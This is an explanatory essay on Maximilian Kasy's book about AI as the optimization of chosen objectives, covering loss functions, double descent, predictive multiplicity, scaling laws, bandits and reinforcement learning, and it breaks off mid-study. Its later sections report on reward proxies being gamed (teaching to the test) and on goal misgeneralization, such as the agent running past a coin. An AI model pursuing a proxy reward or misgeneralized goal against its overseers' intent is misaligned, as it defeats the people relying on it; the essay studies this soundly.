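# How Maximilian Kasy's "The Means of Prediction" explains machine learning as the optimization of chosen objectives

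## What does Kasy mean when he says that AI is optimization?

*The Means of Prediction: How AI Really Works (and Who Benefits)* (2025) is a book on artificial intelligence for general readers by Maximilian Kasy, an economist at the University of Oxford. Kasy argues that all of AI is optimization, meaning that people build a system to maximize some measurable quantity, such as clicks on advertisements. He also makes the political argument that somebody has to choose that quantity, and that most public disputes about AI are fundamentally about who gets to choose it.

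Kasy studied mathematics, took a master's degree in statistics at Berkeley, and teaches machine learning theory to graduate students at Oxford. He also studies economic inequality, including pilot programmes for guaranteed jobs and basic incomes. He told the Stone Center (2025), a centre for inequality research in New York, that he had long pursued statistics and politics separately, and that AI brought them together.

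The book has 218 pages and no mathematics. Its five parts are an introduction, "How AI Works", "Machine Power", "Regulating Algorithms" and "Old Problems, New Challenges". The second part has six chapters. The first defines AI. The next four cover, in turn, supervised learning, overfitting and underfitting (taking chance patterns for real ones, and missing real ones), deep learning, and the trade-off between trying new options and using what has worked so far. The last summarizes the key ideas.

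### Data in, actions out

In his introduction, Kasy defines AI as the building of "systems for automated decision-making to maximize some measurable reward". A decision here is any action a system can take, such as showing a post, rejecting a job applicant or printing a word. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024), a working paper that preceded the book, describes the process as a flow, with data going in and chosen actions coming out. Because the reward must be measurable, a company that wants its users to be well informed can't have a system maximize that until someone has found a number to represent it.

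The number is called the objective. It is a reward if engineers want to make it large, as with ad clicks or games won, and a loss, usually a measure of prediction error, if they want to make it small. The two differ only in sign, since making a loss small is the same as making its negative large.

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of objective can change the result. A social media feed has room for one of two posts. Of every 1,000 people who see an angry rumour about a local politician, 80 click on it and 20 say the next day that they were glad to have seen it. For a guide to the new bus timetable, the figures are 50 and 45. The feed shows the rumour if the objective is clicks and the guide if the objective is later satisfaction. The posts, the data and the procedure (pick the post with the larger number) are the same in both cases.

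The company still has to make a choice if it combines the two measures. Suppose it adds them, counting each glad reader as *w* clicks. The rumour then scores 80 + 20*w* and the timetable 50 + 45*w*, so the rumour wins if *w* is below 1.2 and the timetable wins if it is above. The company cannot determine which *w* to use from data on readers. Someone has to set it, and Kasy means this almost physically, in that somebody must type into a computer, "This is the measure of reward that we care about."

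Most real systems predict something first and act on the prediction. Kasy's working paper has a formula for this, which a bank deciding on loans can illustrate. Let *X* be what the bank knows about an applicant, *Y* the repayment, and *h*(*X*) the bank's rule, equal to 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The objective is

E[*h*(*X*) · (*Y* − *c*)],

where E stands for the average over new applicants and *c* is a threshold. Every approved applicant adds *Y* − *c* to the total and every refused one adds nothing, so the best rule is to lend whenever predicted repayment is above *c*. With *c* at 0.9, an applicant with a predicted repayment of 0.95 gets the loan and one with 0.8 does not. A lender out for profit would put *c* where a loan breaks even. A public lender trying to get credit to poorer households might put it lower, and could use exactly the same prediction software.

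According to Tao (2026), who reviews the book in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, Kasy compares reward with utility, the quantity that people supposedly maximize in economics. He concludes that reward is prescriptive as well as descriptive, which is why it causes social conflict. When an economist models a shopper as maximizing utility, the utility function summarizes choices the shopper has already made. Engineers write a reward function first, and the system's choices follow from it. A reward function therefore still decides who gets a loan when people object to it, while a poor utility function only describes shoppers badly.

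### The textbook behind the definition

Kasy took his definition from the 2016 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They describe an agent as something that receives information through sensors and acts on its surroundings through actuators. Its program maps everything it has sensed so far to an action. As Kasy quotes them, a rational agent picks whichever action "is expected to maximize its performance measure", which Kasy calls "reward", given what it has sensed and any knowledge its makers built in.

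The two definitions are close but differ slightly. Russell and Norvig set a standard for judging behaviour, and a program could meet it by following rules that someone wrote by hand, without maximizing anything internally. "AI is optimization" sounds more like a description of how the system works. For machine learning, treating the two as the same does little harm at this stage, because training is a search for settings that make a loss small. The definition leaves open whether the trained system then maximizes anything itself.

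In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Russell and Norvig call the practice of giving a machine a fully specified objective the "standard model", and they judge it "probably not the right model in the long run". It works for chess, where the rules supply the objective, but badly for a self-driving car. A car whose only objective was safety would stay in the garage, so someone has to decide how much risk a faster journey is worth and how much the car may annoy other drivers. Russell and Norvig would rather build machines that pursue human objectives but are uncertain what those objectives are, because such machines have a reason to ask permission and defer to people. They concede that almost all AI research so far, and almost all the technical material in their own book, follows the standard model.

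Kasy's definition fairly describes how the field has mostly worked. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) calls it the definition that AI textbooks provide. This is true of the edition he cites, but he doesn't mention Russell and Norvig's later doubts about it. His question about who chooses the objective still applies despite those doubts. If a machine learns its objective by watching people, someone still has to decide which people it watches and what it should do when they disagree. Russell and Norvig partly acknowledge this problem when they warn that humans may have no consistent preferences, individually or as a group.

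They do stress a different point, that a well-meaning person with full control over the objective may still write down the wrong one. Kasy gives this problem much less weight. In the book's first chapter, he lists Russell's work on it among the academic versions of the humans-against-machines story, which he wants to replace.

### What counts as AI

Kasy presents his definition of AI as narrower than "everything related to data" but broader than large language models alone. It includes much that the public may not think of as AI. The examples below come from his book, working paper and brief.

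| System | Data in | Action out | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring filter | Candidate's characteristics | Invite or reject | Later job performance |
| Social media feed | User's history | Post or ad to show | Ad clicks |
| Bail tool | Defendant's history | Detain or release | Crimes before trial (to be made small) |
| Language model | Preceding words | Next word | Prediction error, then human ratings |

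The bail tool doesn't quite fit the word "automated". In an earlier essay, *The Politics of Machine Learning, pt. I* (2019), Kasy wrote that companies sell such predictions to judges, and argued that the predictions effectively settle whether a defendant goes free. That may often be true, but it depends on how judges behave, which the definition cannot establish.

Language models need more explaining, because a chatbot does not obviously maximize one number. Kasy writes in his brief that the reward during training is a weighted combination of how well the model predicts the next word of existing text and how highly its answers score by the criteria set for human raters. The rating stage is part of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and Kasy thinks the owner's values enter most openly there. His point that somebody types in the reward still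 holds, though that person is now partly specifying a procedure for collecting other people's judgements.

Within AI, Kasy separates expert systems from machine learning. Expert systems, dominant until the end of the 1980s, run on knowledge that people coded by hand. Machine learning uses data and statistics instead, and most modern AI belongs to it. He then divides machine learning by where the data come from:

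- In "offline" learning the data are fixed in advance. The main form is supervised learning, which means predicting an outcome from known features after studying labelled examples. Deep learning, which uses neural networks, is one way of doing it.
- In "online" learning, which has nothing to do with the internet, data arrive over time and depend on what the system has already done. A doctor learns whether a new drug works only by prescribing it to someone. Multi-armed bandits (repeated choices among options, where only the chosen option's result is visible) belong here, and so does reinforcement learning, where actions also change the later situation.

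Kasy's description of AI as optimization fits expert systems least well. A program that applies a physician's rules of diagnosis may perform very well by a measure that no one has written down. Kasy was right to qualify the claim when he told the Stone Center that "pretty much all of AI is optimization".

### From 2019 to 2026

Kasy had developed the main elements six years before the book. In June 2019, while at Harvard, he published his essay on machine learning for lay readers, which has a section headed "Which masters do they serve?" Two months later, in *No Data in the Void*, Kasy (2019) quoted Russell and Norvig on the rational agent and concluded, as he still does, that building an AI system requires choosing an objective and that this choice is a value judgement.

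His emphasis was different then. He discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity while making paper clips, and he objected to people who dismissed it as unrealistic, because milder versions already existed. Employment agencies were using software to maximize the share of proposed matches that ended in a job. Kasy argued that this objective, combined with penalties for refusing an offer, could push people into work below their skills. The danger in this example is an objective that is too narrow. By 2025 he was stressing objectives that suit their owners well, and he answered "I don't think so" when the Stone Center asked whether humanity might ever face a machine like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

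In *Democratic control of the means of prediction*, the slides for a talk in October 2022, Kasy (2022) proposed treating AI as automated decision-making, or "optimization of a reward, based on data". He contrasted this with the approach of the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who he said treats AI as a production technology, something that changes how much a firm can make with given workers and machines. Kasy had first used the book's title, "The Means of Prediction", in 2021, for a response he and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe wrote to Acemoglu's essay *Redesigning AI* (2021) in a *Boston Review* forum.

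Kasy's definition of the means of prediction changed over time. In the 2022 slides, the phrase covered the reward itself, the data and the work of optimizing. The working paper, released in 2023 and again in April 2024, separates the objective from the means of achieving it, which are data and computing infrastructure. The book lists four means (data, computing power, expertise and energy), and Kasy argues that whoever holds them gets to set the objective, which the slides had counted among the means. The January 2026 brief keeps the book's scheme and adds an analysis of how a system's performance depends on data and computing power.

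### Why explain it to everyone?

Kasy wants people affected by automated decisions to have a say in the objectives. That requires public debate, which looks hopeless if only specialists can understand AI. He thinks the technology industry encourages the belief that only specialists can, and he told the Stone Center that companies in effect tell policymakers, "We're the smart guys. Just leave it to us." Tao reports that the book treats this "expert-only" view as a myth that concentrates authority in the industry and the experts close to it. In Part II, Kasy tries to dispel the myth by showing that the basic ideas are neither very hard nor very new.

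The labour economist David Autor finds this persuasive. In a review of *The Means of Prediction*, Autor (2026) writes that nobody needs to be an automotive engineer to vote on who has the right of way at a crosswalk. On this view, citizens have to judge the decision problem, meaning the objective, the data and the choices open to the system, but not the inner workings of the neural network.

The analogy is useful for questions about whose interests should count, but less useful for predicting what a machine will do once it starts maximizing, because people have long experience with crosswalks and very little with systems that take objectives literally. A citizens' panel might readily approve a bail system that aims for the fewest possible crimes before trial. The system would meet that objective by detaining every defendant, unless the panel also decided how much weight to give the harm of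 locking up someone harmless. Tao adds that even a well-chosen objective may not reveal what a large neural network has learned to do, since a system trained to predict exam results can come to rely on hidden proxies that its stated goal doesn't mention.

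## How does the book explain learning to predict, and is the explanation right?

A bank that lends to everyone whose predicted repayment is above a threshold can get its predictions from supervised learning. The bank gathers records of its past loans, each with features *X* (income, debts, years in the job) and an outcome *Y* (whether the borrower repaid). An algorithm then searches for a function *g* that turns features into a prediction, *g*(*X*). In the book's introduction, Kasy treats face recognition as the same kind of problem, with an image as *X* and a person's identity as *Y*.

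### Superstition and stubbornness

Kasy's working paper gives the quantity that a good *g* should make small:

E[*l*(*g*(*X*), *Y*)].

Here *l* is the loss function, which scores one prediction against what happened. For yes-or-no outcomes, Kasy uses a loss of 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. For quantities, he uses squared error, (*g*(*X*) − *Y*)², so a miss of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a miss of 1. E is again the average over cases the algorithm has not seen.

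The function *g* has to work on new applicants. If it memorized every past borrower, it would have zero loss on the bank's records but no basis for predicting whether the next applicant will repay. Similarly, if all five people who applied on a Friday the 13th happened to repay, a flexible enough *g* will treat the date as a good sign. This is overfitting, which Kasy compares to superstition. He compares underfitting to stubbornness, a refusal to learn from contrary evidence. A rule that uses only income, not debts, underfits. The comparison with stubbornness is a little off, because a stubborn person could still change their mind, while the income-only rule cannot use information about debts, however many loans the bank adds to its records.

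Statisticians call the two sources of error "variance" and "bias". Variance is how much *g* would change if the bank had happened to lend to a different set of people. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because *g* is too simple. More data reduces variance. A more complex *g* reduces bias but raises variance.

To find the right balance, engineers hide some of the data from the algorithm, train several versions of *g* on the rest, and keep the version that does best on the hidden part. They do this because, as Kasy puts it, "hindsight is easy", so a test on data the algorithm has already seen would reward memorizing. He calls the method cross-validation, though statisticians usually reserve that name for a variant in which each part of the data is hidden in turn. His explanation is otherwise standard and correct.

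Kasy describes a limit of this test in the working paper. A bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to, so its hidden loans can show how well *g* predicts for applicants like its past borrowers, but not for the kind it has always refused.

The choice of *l* can also determine which model scores better. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to predict whether inmates will return to prison within five years of release. For people released in 2019, RisCanvi was right 71.5% of the time and a simple new scoring model 64.6%. But only 29% of these people returned to prison, so predicting "no return" for everybody would have been right about 71% of the time. RisCanvi missed 84% of those who did return, while the new model missed 17%. RisCanvi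 is better if every mistake counts the same, but the new model is better if those who returned and those who didn't count equally as groups. Averaged across the two groups, its accuracy is 70%, against 55% for RisCanvi. Kasy's question about who picks the objective therefore applies to the prediction step too, before anyone has decided what to do with the prediction.

### Neural networks

In deep learning, *g* is a neural network. In his Oxford course slides, *Deep Neural Nets*, Kasy (2025) describes this as "regression with complicated functional forms", meaning ordinary statistical curve-fitting with a very elaborate curve. The network's basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, then adds the results and a constant. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's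 inputs, and the last layer produces the prediction. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

Training means finding parameters that make the loss small, usually by gradient descent. For example, a model with one weight *θ* might predict *θ* times 2 when the right answer is 6. If *θ* starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as *θ* changes, here −16, so increasing *θ* slightly reduces the error. The algorithm increases *θ* by a small fraction of 16, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The squared error drops to 5.76, and after another step to about 2.1. A real network does this for all its parameters at once.

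Computing the gradient from all the data at every step would take too long, so engineers use a small random batch each time. Kasy explains that this is efficient because the noise in the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, while the work grows in proportion to the batch size. A batch of 100 examples gives an estimate ten times as noisy as a batch of 10,000, but takes a hundredth of the work.

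A network with enough parameters will start to memorize its training data if it is trained for too long. Cross-validation often takes too much computation for large networks, so engineers commonly use early stopping instead. They set some data aside, check the loss on it as training proceeds, and stop when that loss starts to rise.

Language models fit the same scheme, with the next word as *Y*, so existing text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. In his brief, Kasy says such models have around 100 billion parameters and are trained on text from essentially the entire internet, including transcribed YouTube videos.

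This is an accurate account of the main stage of training, though post-training then changes what the model is optimized for. Kasy also calls these models essentially a compressed version of the internet, and in the working paper he compares trained networks to databases that interpolate between stored examples. These comparisons are less reliable. Training improves a network's score at next-word prediction, but a reader can infer little from that about what the network has to learn to score well. The book covers the matter only briefly, and Tao counts one short subsection on chatbots.

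### The U-shaped curve

The brief reprints a figure from the book that plots prediction error against model complexity. As complexity increases, error on the training data falls steadily, while error on new data falls and then rises. The best model is at the bottom of the U-shaped curve for new data.

Many researchers have found a different shape, in which error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this double descent in 2019, though *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect to three decades earlier. The peak comes near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, and many neural networks have far more than that.

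The brief cites a 2023 paper by Francis Bach with "double descent" in its title, but only as further reading on another topic, and it never tells readers what the term means. Kasy knows the subject well. For specialists, Kasy (2026), in *Double descent in linear models*, derives the effect for ordinary linear regression with *n* observations and *d* coefficients. The average error on new cases, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is

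- *σ*² · *d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) when *d* is smaller than *n* − 1, and
- *σ*² · *n*/(*d* − *n* − 1) + *b*² · (*d* − *n*)/*d* when *d* is larger than *n* + 1.

Here *σ*² is the amount of noise in the outcomes and *b*² measures the strength of the true relationship. Kasy's illustration has *n* = 100, *σ*² = 1 and *b*² = 4, which gives these values:

| Coefficients (*d*) | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
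|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra error | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

With about as many coefficients as observations, there is essentially one way to fit every data point, noise included, and it requires extreme coefficients. With many more coefficients, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which is much less extreme. The second descent does occur, but in this example the error never falls back to its level at 50 coefficients, and it rises slowly again beyond about 200. Predicting zero for everybody would give an error of 4. The example puts large models at a disadvantage because the extra coefficients add no new information. When they do add information, as Kasy notes later in the slides, the unexplained noise shrinks and a larger model can predict better than a smaller one.

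Recent work mostly agrees on how the two curves fit together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes double descent largely to variance, which rises sharply near the peak and can shrink beyond it, so the split of error into bias and variance still holds. Kasy argues that the peak disappears with proper tuning, including early stopping, and appears only when engineers train a model "to completion". Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, reach the same view and add that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They also suspect that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025), which uses genetic data on tuberculosis, goes further, hypothesizing that the U returns when researchers measure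 complexity along several dimensions instead of one.

So Kasy's figure is right if "complexity" means how closely training allows a model to follow its data. The brief hints at this reading when it says that training time determines "effective model complexity". A lay reader is more likely to take complexity to mean size, and wrongly conclude that a big enough network must overfit. The brief could have prevented this misunderstanding with one sentence.

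### Same accuracy, different people

Quite different methods, when carefully tuned, often have about the same average error. In a passage that Autor quotes from the book, Kasy goes further and says of supervised learning algorithms that "they will all give roughly the same predictions". He therefore thinks it matters little which one engineers use. He is more guarded in his working paper, where he says that deep learning often does worse than simpler methods on small datasets, such as those common in education and labour markets.

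Two models with the same average error can make different predictions. Suppose each is correct for 90 of the same 100 people. They agree on everyone if they are wrong about the same ten, and disagree about 20 people if none of their mistakes overlap. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree about 18 people on average.

Statisticians have long known about this. In 2001 Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues later described a related problem, underspecification, in which the same data and training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data but may behave differently in new conditions. Researchers now use the term "predictive multiplicity" when equally accurate models make different predictions for the same case. How much of it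 they find depends partly on what they count as equally accurate. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) counts every model whose error is within a tolerance *ε* of a chosen reference model's error, and someone has to set *ε* for each application.

In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients' predicted diagnoses depended on the random seed, an arbitrary number used to start training. Models disagreed less where they were more accurate, as one would expect, because two models that give different answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right.

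The Catalan study is the best test of Kasy's sentence, and it supports the sentence fairly well. Singh and Castillo built 78 scoring models with similar accuracy but very different weights. Two models picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. Under their mathematical bound, models that are wrong as often as their basic scoring model could agree as little as 54% of the time. But at least some of the models disagreed about roughly 30% of people, or some 560 of the 1,881 releases in the test. Most of these cases were close to the cut-off between the two predictions. The result may also overstate the support for Kasy's sentence, because all 78 models had to meet extra conditions on fairness and on how each feature could affect the score. Earlier studies without those conditions often found more disagreement.

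"Roughly the same" is therefore reasonable on average and for most inmates, whom all 78 models would treat identically, but wrong for a sizeable minority near the threshold. For them, the choice of model can decide whether they get parole. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier research found that people from minority groups are over-represented among those affected.

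Researchers have proposed two ways to deal with this. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as overall. They suggest that providers retrain a model several times, count the conflicting predictions for each person, and report the count to whoever uses the system. Singh and Castillo would give each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. Compared with their basic scoring model, this cuts false alarms from 43% to 28% of those who stay out of prison, but it raises missed cases from 17% to 31% of those who return. Kasy wants the public to debate trade-offs like this, but this one arises at a step he treats as a technical detail.

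### How far does more data go?

For language models, Kasy's slides and brief give a formula for how the average loss depends on scale. It comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind:

*L* = *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28 + *L*₀.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. *A* and *B* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and *L*₀ is a lower limit on the loss, which exists because language is partly unpredictable. Ten times the data cuts the data term to about 52% of its previous value, and halving the term takes about twelve times the data. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage, since the other two terms don't change.

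The exponents are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data from the original study's charts, fitted the formula again and got about 0.35 and 0.37. With a data exponent of 0.37, ten times the data cuts the data term to about 43% of its previous value, so data helps noticeably more than Kasy's figures imply. The new exponents still give diminishing returns, which Kasy's argument requires.

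The formula is also hard to reconcile with the U-shaped curve in the same brief. In the formula, a larger *N* always lowers *L* when *D* is fixed. The two are compatible only if complexity in the figure means something other than the number of parameters.

A larger *N* can't remove the data term, which is the basis for Kasy's claim that data are the most fundamental limit on progress. In the brief, Kasy argues that companies have used up most of the available text. He expects some gains from lower-quality text, human annotation and extra computation when a user submits a prompt, but thinks none of these will overcome the limit.

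His argument is strongest where nobody can produce more data. The United States has been through the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis only once, and no algorithm can give economic forecasters more examples. The argument is much weaker for self-driving cars. In a January 2026 brief, he wrote that the promise of safe autonomous driving through statistical learning "has not materialized thus far". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figures are the company's own, and California barred its cars from freeways that November after several drove into a construction closure. Kasy could also reply that such cars combine many techniques, as he acknowledged in the brief.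 Even so, safe driverless cars exist, which a reader of the brief would not expect.

Language models have also kept improving without the slowdown his argument suggests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it put that length at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, mostly in software. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

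This is consistent with the formula, which predicts the loss on the next word, not how long a task a model can finish. The mistake is to treat a limit on text as a limit on what the systems can do. Kasy himself names chess and Go as an exception, since systems got past the shortage of data there by playing vast numbers of games against themselves. Software is more like Go than he allows, because a computer can often check whether a program works, and a model can learn from its own attempts. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, where the comparison with games is less useful.

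## How does the book explain learning from rewards, and do trained systems pursue them?

A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. A system that makes the same kind of choice many times can get around this by occasionally trying an option that looks worse. The fifth chapter of Part II covers the resulting trade-off between exploration (trying an option to learn about it) and exploitation (using whatever has worked best so far).

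The simplest version is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In Kasy's working paper, cases arrive one at a time. For each case *i* the system picks an option, sees the outcome *Y*ᵢ, and uses everything it has seen so far to make the next choice. It should make the average outcome over *T* cases as large as possible:

(*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*_T)/*T*.

### Trying things out

Suppose a website has two ads, and visitors click on ad A 15% of the time and on ad B 10% of the time. The system doesn't know these rates, so it starts by showing each ad five times. Ad A gets no clicks with probability 0.85⁵, or about 44%. If that happens and ad B gets one click, B's record is 20% against 0% for A, and a system that never explores will show B from then on. B's record will drift down towards 10% but stay above zero, and the system will collect no new data on A to correct the mistake. The site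 loses about 50 clicks per 1,000 visitors.

A simple remedy is to keep showing the apparently worse ad to one visitor in 20. Over 10,000 visitors, ad A then appears 500 times and gets about 75 clicks, which is enough to show that it is better. If A's true rate had been 5%, the same exploration would have lost about 25 clicks out of 1,000. Better methods explore a lot at first and less as evidence builds up.

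How much exploration is worthwhile depends on *T*. Better information about ad A helps the site little if only 20 more visitors are coming, but a lot if a million are. *T* is therefore part of the objective, and someone has to choose it. The choice is more serious in clinical trials, another of Kasy's examples. Some patients get a treatment that currently looks worse so that doctors can treat later patients better, and *T* determines how many later patients count.

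### Planning ahead

Showing an ad to one visitor doesn't change who arrives next. In chess, though, every move changes the position that the player has to deal with later, and reinforcement learning is meant for problems like this. Kasy writes *Q*(*X*, *W*) for the future reward that a system can expect if it makes move *W* in position *X*. His working paper then gives the Bellman equation, the standard way to break this quantity down:

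*Q*(*X*ᵢ, *W*ᵢ) = E[*Y*ᵢ + *Q*(*X*ᵢ₊₁, *W*ᵢ₊₁)].

In words, a move's value is its immediate reward, *Y*, plus the expected value of the player's next move after the opponent replies. In chess, *Y* is zero until the game ends, so almost all of a move's value comes from the second term. If taking a pawn leads to a position with a 50% chance of winning and sacrificing a knight leads to one with a 60% chance, the system should sacrifice the knight.

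The system has to learn these chances. Suppose it values the sacrifice at 0.60, plays it, and after the opponent's reply estimates the value of its best next move at 0.70. It treats 0.70 like the correct answer in supervised learning and moves its old estimate part of the way there, perhaps to 0.61. Kasy calls this a recursive form of supervised learning, because the system's own later estimates serve as labels for its earlier ones until the game ends and the actual result provides the label.

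His description leaves out the planning that the best-known systems also used. Before each move, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searched through possible continuations and used its learned estimates to judge the positions it reached. The working paper's equation also assumes that the system can observe everything relevant about its situation, which is true in chess but not in poker or most conversations.

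### How language models are really trained

Kasy fits language models into this scheme by treating their reward as a weighted combination of next-word prediction and human ratings. OpenAI did something much like this in 2022 when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One version added a next-word prediction term, with a weight that engineers chose, to the score for human ratings. That score came from a reward model, a second network that had learned from raters' comparisons to predict which answers they would prefer. To discourage the model from moving far from its earlier behaviour, OpenAI also subtracted a penalty, *β* · log(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is the probability the model now gives an answer and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. For an answer that has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3*β*.

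Most post-training now runs in stages with different objectives. In a 2025 paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it made its R1 model from a network that it had already trained to predict text:

1. Engineers trained the network to imitate a few thousand worked examples.
2. They used reinforcement learning on problems, mainly in mathematics and coding, whose answers a program could check.
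3. They trained it to imitate about 800,000 further examples, most of them filtered from a model's own output.
4. They used reinforcement learning again, combining checked answers with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

A weighted sum defines one best model for any given set of weights. When training happens in stages, the result also depends on their order and on when engineers stop each one, since later training can partly undo earlier training. R1's training did not maximize a single number from beginning to end, though "weighted combination" is a fair summary for lay readers.

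Kasy's brief is less accurate about mathematics and coding, where it describes models as "trained to predict the solutions" of problems. This fits the imitation stages, but in the reinforcement learning stages, DeepSeek's model wrote its own attempts and a program scored them. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the words of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely.

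The model never has to see a worked solution, so it can find methods that nobody showed it. Kasy's general definition and his account of reinforcement learning both cover this well, but he misclassifies the kind of learning involved. The mistake matters because a reward for correct final answers doesn't specify how the model should reach them.

Companies also publish long documents in ordinary language about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These aren't measurable objectives, but they affect training once someone turns them into examples to imitate or into scores, for instance by having another model judge which of two answers better follows a written principle. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report in *Beneficial Trait RL* that OpenAI has used reinforcement learning on scenarios that target traits such as truthfulness, and has seen improvements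 on several tests of alignment. They reproduced the main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. So a company can turn "be truthful" into a number, but it then maximizes a grader's score for truthfulness, and a different grader might score the same answer differently.

### What the reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning researchers often assume that any goal can be expressed as maximizing a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list this "reward hypothesis" among the dogmas of their field. Kasy raises the more practical concern that some of what people care about can't be measured.

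Kasy takes his argument from a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. For example, a teacher with 30 hours a week can drill pupils for a test or hold discussions that make them curious. On a flat salary, the teacher might do some of each. If the school pays a bonus for test scores, the teacher earns more for every hour moved from discussion to drilling. This is known as "teaching to the test", and it may leave pupils worse educated even though their scores have improved. A flat salary may therefore be the better contract.

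An algorithm that maximizes a measured reward has the same incentive, and Kasy argues that the problem gets worse as the algorithm gets better at maximizing. He concludes that people may sometimes have to avoid using powerful optimizers at all. He also points to medical research on surrogate outcomes, which researchers may measure when waiting to see whether patients survive would take too long. Blood pressure, for example, works as a surrogate if the treatment affects survival only through blood pressure, but not if the treatment also damages the liver.

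The comparison with teachers is imperfect because a flat salary works when teachers care about their pupils anyway, as many do, whereas a chess program without a reward for winning has nothing to make it play well. Language models fall in between, since they learn many human habits from text before anyone rewards them for being helpful. Light post-training may therefore preserve useful behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

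One proposed solution is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes people and works out what reward would make their behaviour optimal. Kasy replies that this can correct the weights on things the system measures but can't add things it doesn't measure. If a teacher spends ten hours on discussions that barely affect test scores, a system that observes only lesson plans and scores might infer that discussions are valuable, which goes slightly further than Kasy allows. But the system would then maximize hours of discussion, counting ten dull hours as much as ten good ones.

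### Do trained systems want their reward?

So far the problem has been a reward that leaves something out. A system can also go wrong even when nobody objects to the reward, because training selects behaviour that scores well, and many different internal rules can produce the same behaviour.

Alex Turner made the argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of an AI rewarded for picking up trash. Training may strengthen a rule such as "if something that looks like trash is near the centre of view, grab it". The rule earns reward but doesn't refer to it. On this view, reward is more like a breeder's choice of which dogs to mate than something the dogs are trying to get.

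In the same year, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and running right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not favour either goal.

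Kasy's distinction between optimization errors and disputed objectives fits this case poorly. The agent was already doing as well as it could on the old levels, so more optimization there would not have helped, even though Kasy could call its missing coins in the new levels an optimization error.

Even in plain supervised learning, training may not produce exactly the predictions that would minimize the loss. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, trained a well-known neural network to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, about 1.3% of which were labeled as pneumonia. They used three versions of the loss, weighting pneumonia cases at 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99 and other cases at 0.3, 0.1 or 0.01, and averaged the results of 400 training runs for each version.

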